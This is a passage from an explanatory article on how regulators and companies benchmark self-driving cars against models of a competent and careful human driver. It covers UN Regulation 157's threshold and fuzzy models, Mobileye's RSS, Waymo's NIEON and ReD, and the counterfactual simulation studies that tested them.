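Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This shows that the car's sensors collected enough information to prevent the collision. It is weaker evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, since Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this case. Uber also said that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at up to 25 mph, where the car has more time to classify what it sees.

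The NTSB made six recommendations. In two, it asked the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require safety assessments from companies testing automated vehicles and to evaluate those assessments. In two more, it asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the association of state vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed the recommendation to Uber in April 2024, by which time another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

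None of the six specified how early or how hard an automated car must brake. Regulators can set such a standard with a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a human driver that the car must match or beat.

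## The "competent and careful driver" in UN Regulation 157

In much of the world, a car that drives itself on motorways must meet UN Regulation 157 before it can be sold. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without supervision on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can do something else but must take over when prompted. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h.

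*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires that an active system not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have prevented it. The system does not fail if that driver would also have crashed, although the drafters expected automated systems to avoid some of those collisions too. Approval authorities need to judge what is preventable across a huge number of combinations of speed and distance, and they cannot test a careful human driver in all of them. An annex to the regulation therefore replaces the driver with two mathematical models.

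Other requirements involve no comparison with a human. At up to 60 km/h, the car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. At higher speeds, it only needs a strategy for reducing the danger. The duty to avoid a collision would not have applied in Tempe, where both the car and the pedestrian exceeded these limits. Like Uber, the drafters defined an emergency by how hard the car would have to brake. If it would have to brake at more than 5 m/s², the system performs an emergency manoeuvre to avoid or soften the collision.

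### A driver made of thresholds

The models cover three situations: a car cuts in from the next lane, a car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals something slower, or a car ahead brakes suddenly. Cutting in is the hardest to model, because someone has to decide when a car drifting sideways has started to change lanes.

One of the two models settles this with fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, its simulated driver works through these steps:

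1. He ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane. Cars normally wander by that much.
2. He takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before he can start to brake.
4. He brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds. Otherwise he waits until it is.
5. His braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² in 0.6 seconds and stays there. He never steers.

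Suppose the other car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts. It shrinks by another 5.5 m while the brakes build up to full force, which also cuts the speed difference to 7.7 m/s. Full braking removes the remaining speed difference over another 7.7² / (2 × 7.6), or 3.9 m. The simulated driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m when the other car leaves its wandering zone. A gap of 25 m leaves 4 m to spare, while a gap of 20 m leads to a collision at a relative speed of nearly 14 km/h. Under this model, a collision by an automated car is preventable in the 25 m case but not in the 20 m case.

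The 2-second threshold causes no problem in this example, but it would at very large speed differences. If the difference is above about 26 m/s (93 km/h), a driver who waits until 2 seconds before collision cannot brake in time, however far ahead the other car moved over. This could happen to a car travelling at 130 km/h if a vehicle pulled out in front of it at 35 km/h. The annex's sample charts of the model's results for cut-ins stop at 60 km/h.

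The regulation does not explain where the numbers come from. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, traces them to what seems to have been a small group of drivers in a Japanese simulator. The derivation does not appear to have established that these drivers were especially competent or careful.

The main text of the regulation contains a separate formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, the time to collision is more than

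v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the speed difference in m/s and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking. The other car must also have been moving sideways in view for at least 0.72 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m.

This formula starts timing a cut-in later than the threshold model does, so the two give different limits for which collisions a driver could prevent. For example, if a car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide moves sideways at 1.5 m/s, it gets from the edge of its wandering zone to the formula's reference point in about half a second. The system must then avoid a collision if the gap was more than 17 m when the car left that zone. At 0.5 m/s, the limit rises to 27 m. The threshold model's limit is 21 m at both speeds. A cut-in at 1.5 m/s from 19 m is therefore preventable under the formula but not under the model. The formula is binding,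 while the regulation offers the models only as guidance.

### The distance that would always be enough

The threshold model accepts almost any gap as long as nothing happens. A different approach is to calculate the gap a car would need if the car ahead did the worst thing it could. Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules on this principle in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

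d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)² / 2b<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² / 2b<sub>f</sub>

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- b<sub>r</sub> is the least it will brake once it has responded.
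- b<sub>f</sub> is the most the front car could brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its stopping distance after that, and the last subtracts the stopping distance of the front car. If the gap is at least d, the rear car can stop without contact even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. A similar formula covers sideways gaps. When both gaps are too small, the car must decelerate at a rate of at least b<sub>r</sub> after the response time. The name comes from the further aim of working out who was responsible for a collision by checking which driver broke the rules.

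The logic is sound if the assumptions hold, but someone has to choose their values. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.75 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b<sub>r</sub> = 6 m/s² and b<sub>f</sub> = 7 m/s², the safe gap is about 41 m, or 1.4 seconds of travel. If an engineer assumes the rear car will brake at only 4 m/s², the gap doubles to 83 m. In busy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a space that long, and the rear car would keep dropping back to restore it.

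### Braking gently in anticipation

Careful drivers often lift off the accelerator when a neighbouring car starts to edge towards them, and then don't need to brake hard. Neither the threshold model nor RSS reproduces this, because each either does nothing or brakes hard. The Fuzzy Safety Model, the other driver model in the annex, adds responses in between. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value anywhere from 0 to 1.

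The model first checks whether the other car is on course to move into the automated car's path. It compares the time the other car needs to close the sideways gap with the time the automated car needs to overtake it completely. If the other car would close the gap first, the model then checks the distance.

Let u be the speed of the automated car and w the speed of the other car. Two distances mark the ends of the scale:

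d<sub>safe</sub> = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 4) − w² / (2 × 7) + 2

d<sub>unsafe</sub> = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 6) − w² / (2 × 7)

These have the same form as the RSS distance when *a* is zero. At d<sub>safe</sub>, the automated car can stop by braking comfortably, at 4 m/s², with 2 m left over. At d<sub>unsafe</sub>, it has to brake at 6 m/s², the most the model allows. The model subtracts a further 2 m from the gap before comparing it with these distances. As the gap falls from d<sub>safe</sub> to d<sub>unsafe</sub>, the danger value rises from 0 to 1, and the braking rises with it from 0 to 4 m/s². The model calculates a second danger value for emergencies, with the other car's speed held constant. This value becomes positive when comfortable braking would no longer prevent contact, and the braking then rises from 4 to 6 m/s².

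If the automated car is doing 30 m/s and a car doing 20 m/s starts to move across, the three methods call for the following:

| Gap | Threshold model | RSS, with the values above | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Nothing | Nothing | 1.1 m/s² |
| 80 m | Nothing | Nothing | 3.1 m/s² |
| 60 m | Nothing | Full braking | 4 m/s² |
| 18 m | 7.6 m/s² | Full braking | 5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 7.6 m/s² | Full braking | 6 m/s² |

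The table ignores the delay before braking starts. It also assumes that each method has already classified the other car as cutting in, which the Fuzzy Safety Model does much more readily. Two cars 1.8 m wide, each in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, are 1.7 m apart. From 100 m back, the automated car needs about 11 seconds to get past. The model therefore treats the other car as a threat if it moves sideways at only 15 cm per second, which drivers routinely do without meaning to change lanes.

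### Comparing the models on ordinary traffic

The Fuzzy Safety Model comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared it with RSS and with the two models then in the regulation. They found that anticipation greatly reduces how many situations a model classifies as unpreventable. They tested all four models against recordings of real traffic and judged the Fuzzy Safety Model the best at separating preventable from unpreventable situations. Because of these results, the proposal to amend the regulation included it, to set a higher standard for the first automated cars.

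The researchers had designed the winning model themselves. Their recordings also came from drones over German motorways, where people were driving normally and rarely had to react to an emergency. Such data can show that a model fails in situations people handle easily, but they show little about how closely a model matches a good driver when a crash is imminent. Even in this traffic, the Fuzzy Safety Model often braked for neighbouring cars that never crossed the lane marking.

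The model may be more useful for choosing tests than for defining a good driver. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used it in a test campaign to rank preventable cut-ins by difficulty. An authority that can run only a few tests could then pick hard ones. For this, the model only has to rank situations correctly, and it matters less whether a human would have braked when the model does.

### Replaying near-crashes with a different driver

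In counterfactual simulation, researchers take a real event, remove what the driver did and let a driver model drive instead, to see how the model behaves in an emergency. Volvo used this method on the Tempe collision. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) applied it to both of the regulation's driver models.

Their events came from a study in which more than 3,000 American volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar for up to two years. From 685 cut-ins that had ended in a crash or a near-crash, they arrived at 38 near-crashes with good enough video, in which an attentive driver had braked to avoid a slower car. They then went through these steps for each one:

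1. They marked the other car's position by hand in the video and reconstructed its path.
2. They found the moment when the human driver began to brake, which they defined as a deceleration of 0.2 m/s².
3. They deleted the braking, so that the car carried on at a constant speed.
4. They let a driver model take over as soon as it called for braking, while the other car repeated its original path.
5. They compared the model's timing with the human's and checked whether the cars touched.

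They also ran all 38 events with no driver reaction. The cars collided in 24, so a driver who did nothing would have avoided a collision in the other 14.

| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a braking response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical (median) timing compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Share of responses that began while the other car was still fully in its lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

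The threshold model braked later than the human in 27 of its 34 responses. In all three of its crashes, the other car was moving sideways fast. People react faster when a situation is more urgent, but the model doesn't account for sideways speed, and its delay is always 1.15 seconds. With the same car and lane widths as before, a car that drifts across at 0.5 m/s has only just reached the lane marking when the model becomes ready to brake. At 1.5 m/s, the car is already 1.25 m over the line.

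The Fuzzy Safety Model prevented every collision, but partly by reacting to things that most drivers would ignore. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues point out that this could make the model a misleading standard even where it avoids a crash. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards a vehicle in the next lane, straightens up and then swerves into that lane two seconds later. The model avoids a collision because it starts slowing at the first drift. A careful driver might reasonably ignore the drift and then be unable to avoid the swerve, but by the model's standard a careful driver would have prevented the collision.

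### How much 38 events can show

The sample favors the human drivers because it contains only events in which they succeeded. A model that was as good as those drivers, but slow on different occasions, would sometimes have crashed. This selection effect is unlikely to explain the whole result, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes, while the threshold model crashed in three of 34, about 20 times the rate.

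The volunteers were also not an especially careful group. Two thirds of the drivers in the 38 events were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers, and the study identified near-crashes mainly by sudden braking or swerving, which a careful driver seldom needs. But the researchers excluded events in which distraction played a part, and they think the sample resembles average drivers or slightly worse ones. If so, a model of a careful driver ought to have braked earlier than these people did, which makes the threshold model's late braking a more serious flaw.

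The researchers also excluded drivers who steered away instead of braking, because neither model can steer. The other car could not respond to what the model did. All the events took place in the United States, and none tested cases where a car ahead brakes or leaves the lane. Despite these limits, the finding that the threshold model is too slow in fast cut-ins is convincing, because it follows from how the model works as well as from the three crashes.

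The results of any counterfactual simulation depend on the events chosen for it. In another part of his thesis, Olleja describes making artificial rear-end crashes from ordinary driving and near-crashes by replacing the driver with one who never reacts. These crashes were much milder than those in German accident records, and an automatic emergency brake prevented a larger share of them, so a manufacturer who tested only on artificial crashes would overestimate its product. In more than half of the real crashes, the car in front had not braked. The artificial set contained no such crashes, because the method started from events in which the car in front was braking.

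### What a better benchmark would need

If a driver model reacts too slowly, a car could pass its approval and then crash in situations where a human driver would not. If the model is too cautious, authorities might reject a car that is safer than most drivers, or manufacturers might build cars that brake whenever a car in the next lane wobbles, which would annoy the drivers behind. Olleja adds that nobody has made clear how much weight an authority should give to "guidance". A manufacturer might treat the models as the target and stop improving its car once it outperforms them.

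A better model would need to respond to how fast the other car is moving sideways and how soon it will arrive. It would also need to distinguish surprising movements from ordinary ones, as Waymo has tried to do in its models of an attentive human driver.

Even with the right structure, somebody has to decide how good the driver should be. Researchers could ask volunteers to drive carefully and measure what they do, though nobody has checked whether this produces careful driving in an emergency. They could also base the standard on a point in the range of ordinary driving, such as the driver who is safer than 80% of others. This works for one measure but not for several at once. If three measures are unrelated, fewer than one driver in 100 is in the top fifth on all of them, so very few real drivers would meet this standard for a "reasonably safe driver".

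### Writing traffic law as rules

An automated car must also obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. Those rules are written for people, who can be relied on to fill in what the law leaves out. Regulation 157 shows what drafters have to add when they write rules for a machine.

A car changing lanes must not force an approaching driver to slow down unreasonably. For ordinary lane changes, the United Nations regulation turns "unreasonably" into three numbers: the approaching driver should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², should have at least 0.4 seconds before he starts, and should never come closer than the distance the automated car travels in one second. If the automated car is doing 100 km/h and the other driver 130, the gap must be at least

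8.3 × 0.4 + 8.3² / (2 × 3) + 27.8 ≈ 43 m

where 8.3 is the speed difference and 27.8 the automated car's speed, both in m/s. If the other driver has not had a full second to see the car moving sideways before it crosses the line, he gets 1.4 seconds and the gap grows to 51 m. These are sensible numbers, but 2.5 or 3.5 m/s² would have been sensible too. The rule also gives way to any more specific traffic law in the country concerned.

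Exceptions are harder to write down than quantities. The car must stay in its lane, but it may leave to make way for an ambulance, avoid a collision or get round an obstacle that partly blocks the road. It may go round the obstacle only if a normal lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre does not increase the risk. It may make way for an ambulance where national law requires it or where other drivers commonly do so. A program can store the law of each country, but what drivers commonly do is collective knowledge in Collins's sense.

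Researchers who translate traffic law into formal logic run into the same problem. They often use temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "until". A rule in this notation might require a driver to always keep a safe distance from the car ahead, unless that car cut in during the last three seconds. Without the exception, drivers would break the law as soon as someone cut in front of them. But no statute specifies three seconds, so the researchers have to choose the number. German law also forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when someone is behind them. To check that rule, a program would need a list of compelling reasons, and any list will leave some out. A child in the road is a compelling reason, but a plastic bag is one only if the driver could not tell what it was.

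Human drivers brake for a horse and not for a moth without needing a definition, but deciding whom a written rule protects can be difficult. While experts were finishing a new UN regulation in May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. Some of the experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The experts put off the decision.

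### The careful driver in law today

The standard is older than automated cars. In Britain, driving below the level expected of a competent and careful driver is the offence of careless driving, and driving far below it is dangerous driving. A court applies the standard to a single incident that has already happened, and never has to say how many seconds a careful driver would have taken to react. Approval authorities, however, have to judge a car before it has met most of the situations it will face.

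Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The Act does not contain a driver model. It defines a vehicle as driving "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, so a car that crosses a solid line to pass a fallen tree could still qualify.

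The United Nations has also kept the standard. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries such as Canada must write into their own law before it is binding. Both require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They also prohibit the system from relying on software that rewrites itself while driving.

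The new rules, however, rely less on fixed tests with pass marks and more on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and keep reporting on its vehicles on the road. This approach suits driverless cars in cities, where nobody could list every situation in advance as the drafters of Regulation 157 did for three kinds of motorway conflict. It also leaves authorities more to interpret, and experts were still revising the document that explains how to interpret the rules in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

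A manufacturer now has to show for itself that its car matches a careful driver. If it does this by simulation, it needs a driver model that works at junctions and around pedestrians, where the models in Regulation 157 do not apply.

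## Waymo's models of an attentive human driver

Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has built two models of a human driver for city streets. It uses them to judge how well its cars respond when another road user does something dangerous. The response time in these models depends on how the danger develops, whereas the threshold model in Regulation 157 always takes 1.15 seconds to start braking for a car that cuts in.

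### Why a fixed response time fails

Road designers and accident investigators have long used standard response times. In 2000 the human-factors specialist Marc Green proposed about 0.7 seconds for an event the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a complete surprise. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that no fixed response time can work across real traffic, and Green has since discussed the same difficulties.

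People respond sooner when a situation is more urgent. In published experiments where a car ahead braked, the average response time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The time gap between the two cars when the braking began explained 88% of the variation between studies, with drivers usually taking longer to respond when the gap was larger. A model with a fixed response time would therefore respond too late in the most urgent conflicts and too early in those that build up gradually.

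When to start measuring reaction time is also often unclear. A driver on a main road may see a car approaching on a side road for several seconds and have no reason to brake until that car fails to slow down. If researchers measured from the moment the car came into view, the driver would seem to have reacted very slowly. Similarly, a driver approaching a red light expects the brake lights of the car ahead to come on.

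One sign of urgency is looming, the rate at which an approaching object grows in the driver's field of view. A car of width w at a distance d takes up an angle of about w/d, in radians. If the gap is closing at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of

looming = w × v / d²

For a car 1.8 m wide and a closing speed of 5 m/s, looming is 0.0025 radians per second at 60 m, 0.01 at 30 m and 0.04 at 15 m. It quadruples each time the distance halves, so a car can seem still in the distance and then suddenly grow larger. Dividing the car's visual angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time to collision. A driver could therefore judge the time left without knowing the distance or the speed.

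Psychologists often explain the timing of such decisions by evidence accumulation, the theory that the brain keeps a running total of the evidence for acting and the person acts when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the strength of the evidence starts at zero and grows steadily by r each second. The total after t seconds is ½rt², so it reaches a threshold of 1 after √(2/r) seconds. The person responds after one second if r is 2 and after half a second if r is 8. A lower threshold gives faster responses but more false alarms.

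### Starting the clock at surprise

Waymo's first model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), represents a driver who is sober, awake and looking at the hazard. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes NIEON as a driver who does not exist in the human population, because real people's attention sometimes lapses.

Engström and colleagues start NIEON's clock at the first sign that contradicts what the driver expected. To find the response time for a particular conflict, they go through these steps:

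1. They write down what the driver would have expected, for example that the car ahead would keep going.
2. They mark the first visible evidence against this, such as an unexpected brake light.
3. They mark the moment when the danger has become unmistakable. For a car ahead, this is when looming reaches 0.05 radians per second. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a car 1.8 m wide is then about 13 m away.
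4. They take the time between the two marks, which they call the ramp-up time, and calculate

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

with all times in seconds. If the danger is obvious at once, NIEON responds in 0.63 seconds. If it takes two seconds to become obvious, NIEON responds in 1.57.

The formula's two numbers come from 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in the American study of volunteer drivers that Olleja and colleagues also used to test Regulation 157's models. Two people marked the times by hand from video and settled any large disagreements by discussion. Ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation between these drivers, so the formula describes average behavior much better than it predicts what one person will do.

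Engström and colleagues then compared the formula with four simulator studies that they had not used to fit it:

| Ramp-up time | Drivers' average response time | Predicted response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

Green's estimate of 1.25 seconds for brake lights would have been close in the first study but nearly two seconds too short in the last. The formula is more accurate, but is still 0.8 seconds too short in the last study, where drivers were slowest. That error makes NIEON quicker than the real drivers and therefore harder for a car to beat. Some error is unsurprising, because three of the four studies had longer ramp-up times than any of the 36 events.

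Marking videos by hand is slow and involves judgement, so Engström and colleagues sketched an automatic version. A program trained on recorded traffic predicts where another vehicle will be a second later. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the program assigned to what the vehicle actually did. A movement with a probability of 1 in 2 scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 scores 4.6. The simulated driver adds up these scores and responds when the total reaches a threshold.

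### Replaying fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, combined this response time with a model of braking and steering and tested NIEON on reconstructed fatal crashes. The crashes had happened over ten years in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran driverless taxis. In counterfactual simulations, the researchers replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden action, first with Waymo's software and then with NIEON. They compared the two in the 16 cases where an urgent conflict still arose:

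| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe and did not improve the other.

A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance. The injury figures are stronger evidence, because Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's software reduced the risk of injury more than NIEON did in every simulated event. But Waymo first released these results in 2022, so they describe an old version of its software. If NIEON is a realistic model, a sober driver watching the road could have prevented most of these fatal collisions with ordinary human reactions.

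### Testing in 13,000 scenarios

Waymo also uses NIEON to help decide whether its software is ready for a new area. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests against a simulated driver based on human data. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo ran a later version of these tests before it started driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

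The tests covered more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. In one, a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery lorry into the car's path. In another, someone breaks away from a crowd. Waymo's staff act out many of the scenarios on a closed track, using mannequins where people would be in danger, and record what the car's sensors detect. Engineers can then turn a safely staged scenario into an emergency by changing the other road users' positions and speeds in simulation.

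The scenarios fall into 35 groups by type of conflict and who is involved. In every group, Waymo's software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. It must also meet this standard for all vehicles combined and, separately, for all pedestrians and cyclists combined, so good results with cars cannot offset bad results with cyclists.

Several settings make the standard stricter:

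- NIEON responds faster to pedestrians and cyclists than to vehicles, because Waymo uses a smaller constant in the response-time formula.
- In each scenario, Waymo simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts only the best result. A human would have to choose without knowing how each would turn out.
- A collision with an adult pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10%. For a child, the limit is 1.5%.

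Waymo's software met the standard. Kusano and colleagues then checked whether the scenarios covered what happens on real roads. They reviewed 419 collisions from simulations of what might have happened if Waymo's test drivers had not taken control. The collection had no counterpart for 106 of them (25%). Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing situations, but the result shows that a list of emergencies can have large gaps even after years of work.

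The tests also exclude collisions in which another road user runs into a Waymo car that has braked or changed lanes to avoid the original danger. Waymo left these out because it is difficult to predict what other drivers would do, but being hit from behind was a common problem for Uber's test cars. Every scenario contains a real conflict, so the tests cannot measure how often the software brakes when there is no danger.

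### A simulated driver that makes plans

NIEON's formula determines when a driver responds, but a separate model has to supply the braking or steering. In 2026 Schumann and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, published a model that covers both the timing and the maneuver. Waymo calls it the Reference Driver, or ReD.

ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to keep observing what they expect and prefer. A fish expects to be in water, and a driver expects to be in his lane, moving at about the speed he wants and not colliding with anything. The theory gives each possible plan a score called expected free energy:

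expected free energy = −(fit with preferences) − (information gained)

The simulated driver looks for the plan with the lowest score. A plan fits his preferences well if he expects it to keep him in his lane, at his chosen speed and clear of collisions, without harsh braking or steering. Information gained is high if he expects the plan to reduce his uncertainty, for example by giving him a better view past a parked lorry.

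Schumann and colleagues found that removing the information term made almost no difference in the emergencies they studied, because the driver had little opportunity to learn more. Without it, the model works much like a controller that minimises a cost function. Its designers also had to choose the penalties, which are 10,000 points for a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s, 15,000 for leaving the road, and 1,000 for driving in the oncoming lane. By the published formula, braking at 5 m/s² adds 1,250 points every fifth of a second, slightly more than driving in the oncoming lane for the same time.

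ReD repeats these steps five times a second:

1. **Perception.** The simulated driver sees how large the other vehicle appears and how fast it is looming, and works out its distance and speed from these. He cannot detect looming below about 0.002 radians per second. From 50 m behind a car 1.8 m wide, he therefore cannot tell that the gap is closing until the speed difference reaches about 3 m/s.
2. **Prediction.** He imagines 75 possible futures for the other vehicle. Most follow the rules of the road, because the model favours lawful behaviour, such as staying in lane or giving way. Once the vehicle starts to break a rule, the model stops favouring futures in which it complies.
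3. **Surprise.** He compares his current plan with the best outcome he could hope for. The worse the plan now looks, the more surprise he adds to a running total.
4. **Planning.** If the total is below a threshold, he keeps his plan and extends it by a fifth of a second. If it reaches the threshold, he makes a new plan for the next six seconds. He tries 100 random plans, keeps the best ten, tries 100 more that resemble them, and continues for ten rounds.
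5. **Action.** He carries out the first step of the plan. If he has to move his foot from the accelerator to the brake, this takes 0.2 seconds.

Without the bias in the second step, the modeled driver would have to allow for every movement that a nearby car could physically make, and would drive far too cautiously. The Fuzzy Safety Model in Regulation 157 has a similar problem.

### One braking event

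In one simulation, ReD follows another car at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 22.5 m. The car in front suddenly brakes hard.

| Time since the car in front braked | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car in front starts to brake |
| 0.6 s | The simulated driver perceives the braking, and surprise builds up quickly |
| 1.2 s | The surprise reaches the threshold, and he chooses to brake hard |
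| 1.4 s | His foot has moved to the brake, and the car starts to slow |

The model's response time of 1.4 seconds is the sum of 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds for surprise to build up and 0.2 seconds to change pedals. The first two depend on the situation, so the total is not programmed in. The simulated driver brakes instead of changing lanes because, at this speed, slowing down loses fewer points than leaving the lane.

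In another run, both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), only one second apart. The simulated driver perceives the other car's braking after 0.2 seconds and has a new plan after 0.6 seconds. Braking alone may not be enough, so it brakes a little and steers around the other car. Its first plan would leave the car between two lanes for too long, and it has to revise the plan twice.

### Comparing ReD with people

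Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of emergency. For the first, in which the car in front brakes, they ran 896 simulations with different speeds and gaps. The simulated driver took longer to respond when the gap was larger, much as people do in published studies, and braked harder when there was less time. The published studies have too little data on when people swerve to test that part of the model in detail.

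The second comparison used a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. An oncoming car left its lane and crossed into the participant's at one of three angles, with 21 or 22 people facing each:

- At a steep angle, it crossed in front of them. Most people escaped by steering towards the lane it had left.
- At a shallow angle, it entered only part of their lane, and people typically steered towards the edge of the road.
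- At a medium angle, it headed straight for them. Most people collided with it.

ReD usually avoided the crash at the steep and shallow angles but collided in 82.3% of runs at the medium angle. In one of these collisions, the simulated driver braked hard and steered slightly towards the edge of the road, still expecting the oncoming car to return to its own lane. As the car kept coming, the driver made three more plans, but the car's path remained too uncertain for any of them to look safe. The cars collided 1.8 seconds after the driver's first new plan. Schumann and colleagues think people crash here for much the same reason.

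Limited planning also contributed to the collisions. When the researchers let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, the collision rate at the medium angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6%, so faster thinking would have prevented more than a third of those crashes.

In the Leeds study, people typically responded 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the oncoming car began to turn, and the ReD model's response times were similar overall. But people steered sooner at the shallow angle than at the steep one, and ReD did not reproduce this difference. At the shallow angle, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

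For these two comparisons, the researchers had adjusted 13 of the model's settings by hand until its behaviour resembled the human data. They usually tried only three or four values for each setting. A good match was therefore partly a result of this tuning, although, notably, one set of values worked for both emergencies.

The third comparison was a better test because the researchers did not change ReD's settings. It used a simulator study from Guelph, Canada, in which a car turned right at a red light into the participant's path. Turning right on red is legal there if the driver gives way. Both the participants and ReD avoided most collisions when the other car pulled away from a standstill, but they often crashed when it arrived at a steady speed and turned without stopping. ReD's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'.

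The model did predict human timing, but the researchers had to program in a separate assumption for each case, that cars would stay in lane in the head-on case and give way at the junction, instead of giving it one set of traffic rules for every situation. Each case involved only one other vehicle, and none involved a pedestrian. The model does not yet represent how people notice something moving sideways into the road, such as a child stepping off a kerb.

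Schumann and colleagues tried a program trained directly on traffic recordings, which might avoid some of this manual work. It reproduced human behaviour poorly in the head-on case, probably in part because such recordings contain few emergencies.

### A company measuring itself

Waymo employees wrote the NIEON studies, and four of ReD's seven authors work for the company. Even honest researchers have to make choices that could favour their employer, such as which crashes to include, when a driver ought to be surprised and how quickly the model should respond.

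Some of Waymo's choices work against its own cars, such as giving NIEON the best of three manoeuvres. Other researchers can also examine the models, because Engström and colleagues published the response-time formula and Waymo has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use. Waymo says it is working with regulators and standards bodies on how to use such models. ReD needs no hand-marked videos, so it leaves less room for judgement about when surprise begins.

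But an outsider with the code could check only half of the comparison. To repeat all of it, they would also need Waymo's driving software and scenarios. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the scenarios itself and running the manufacturer's software on them. Someone would still have to decide how good the simulated driver should be.

### Whether to copy human limits

If a benchmark driver crashes in the same situations as people, an automated car can crash in them too and still pass. For example, one that collided in four of every five medium-angle encounters would do as well as ReD.

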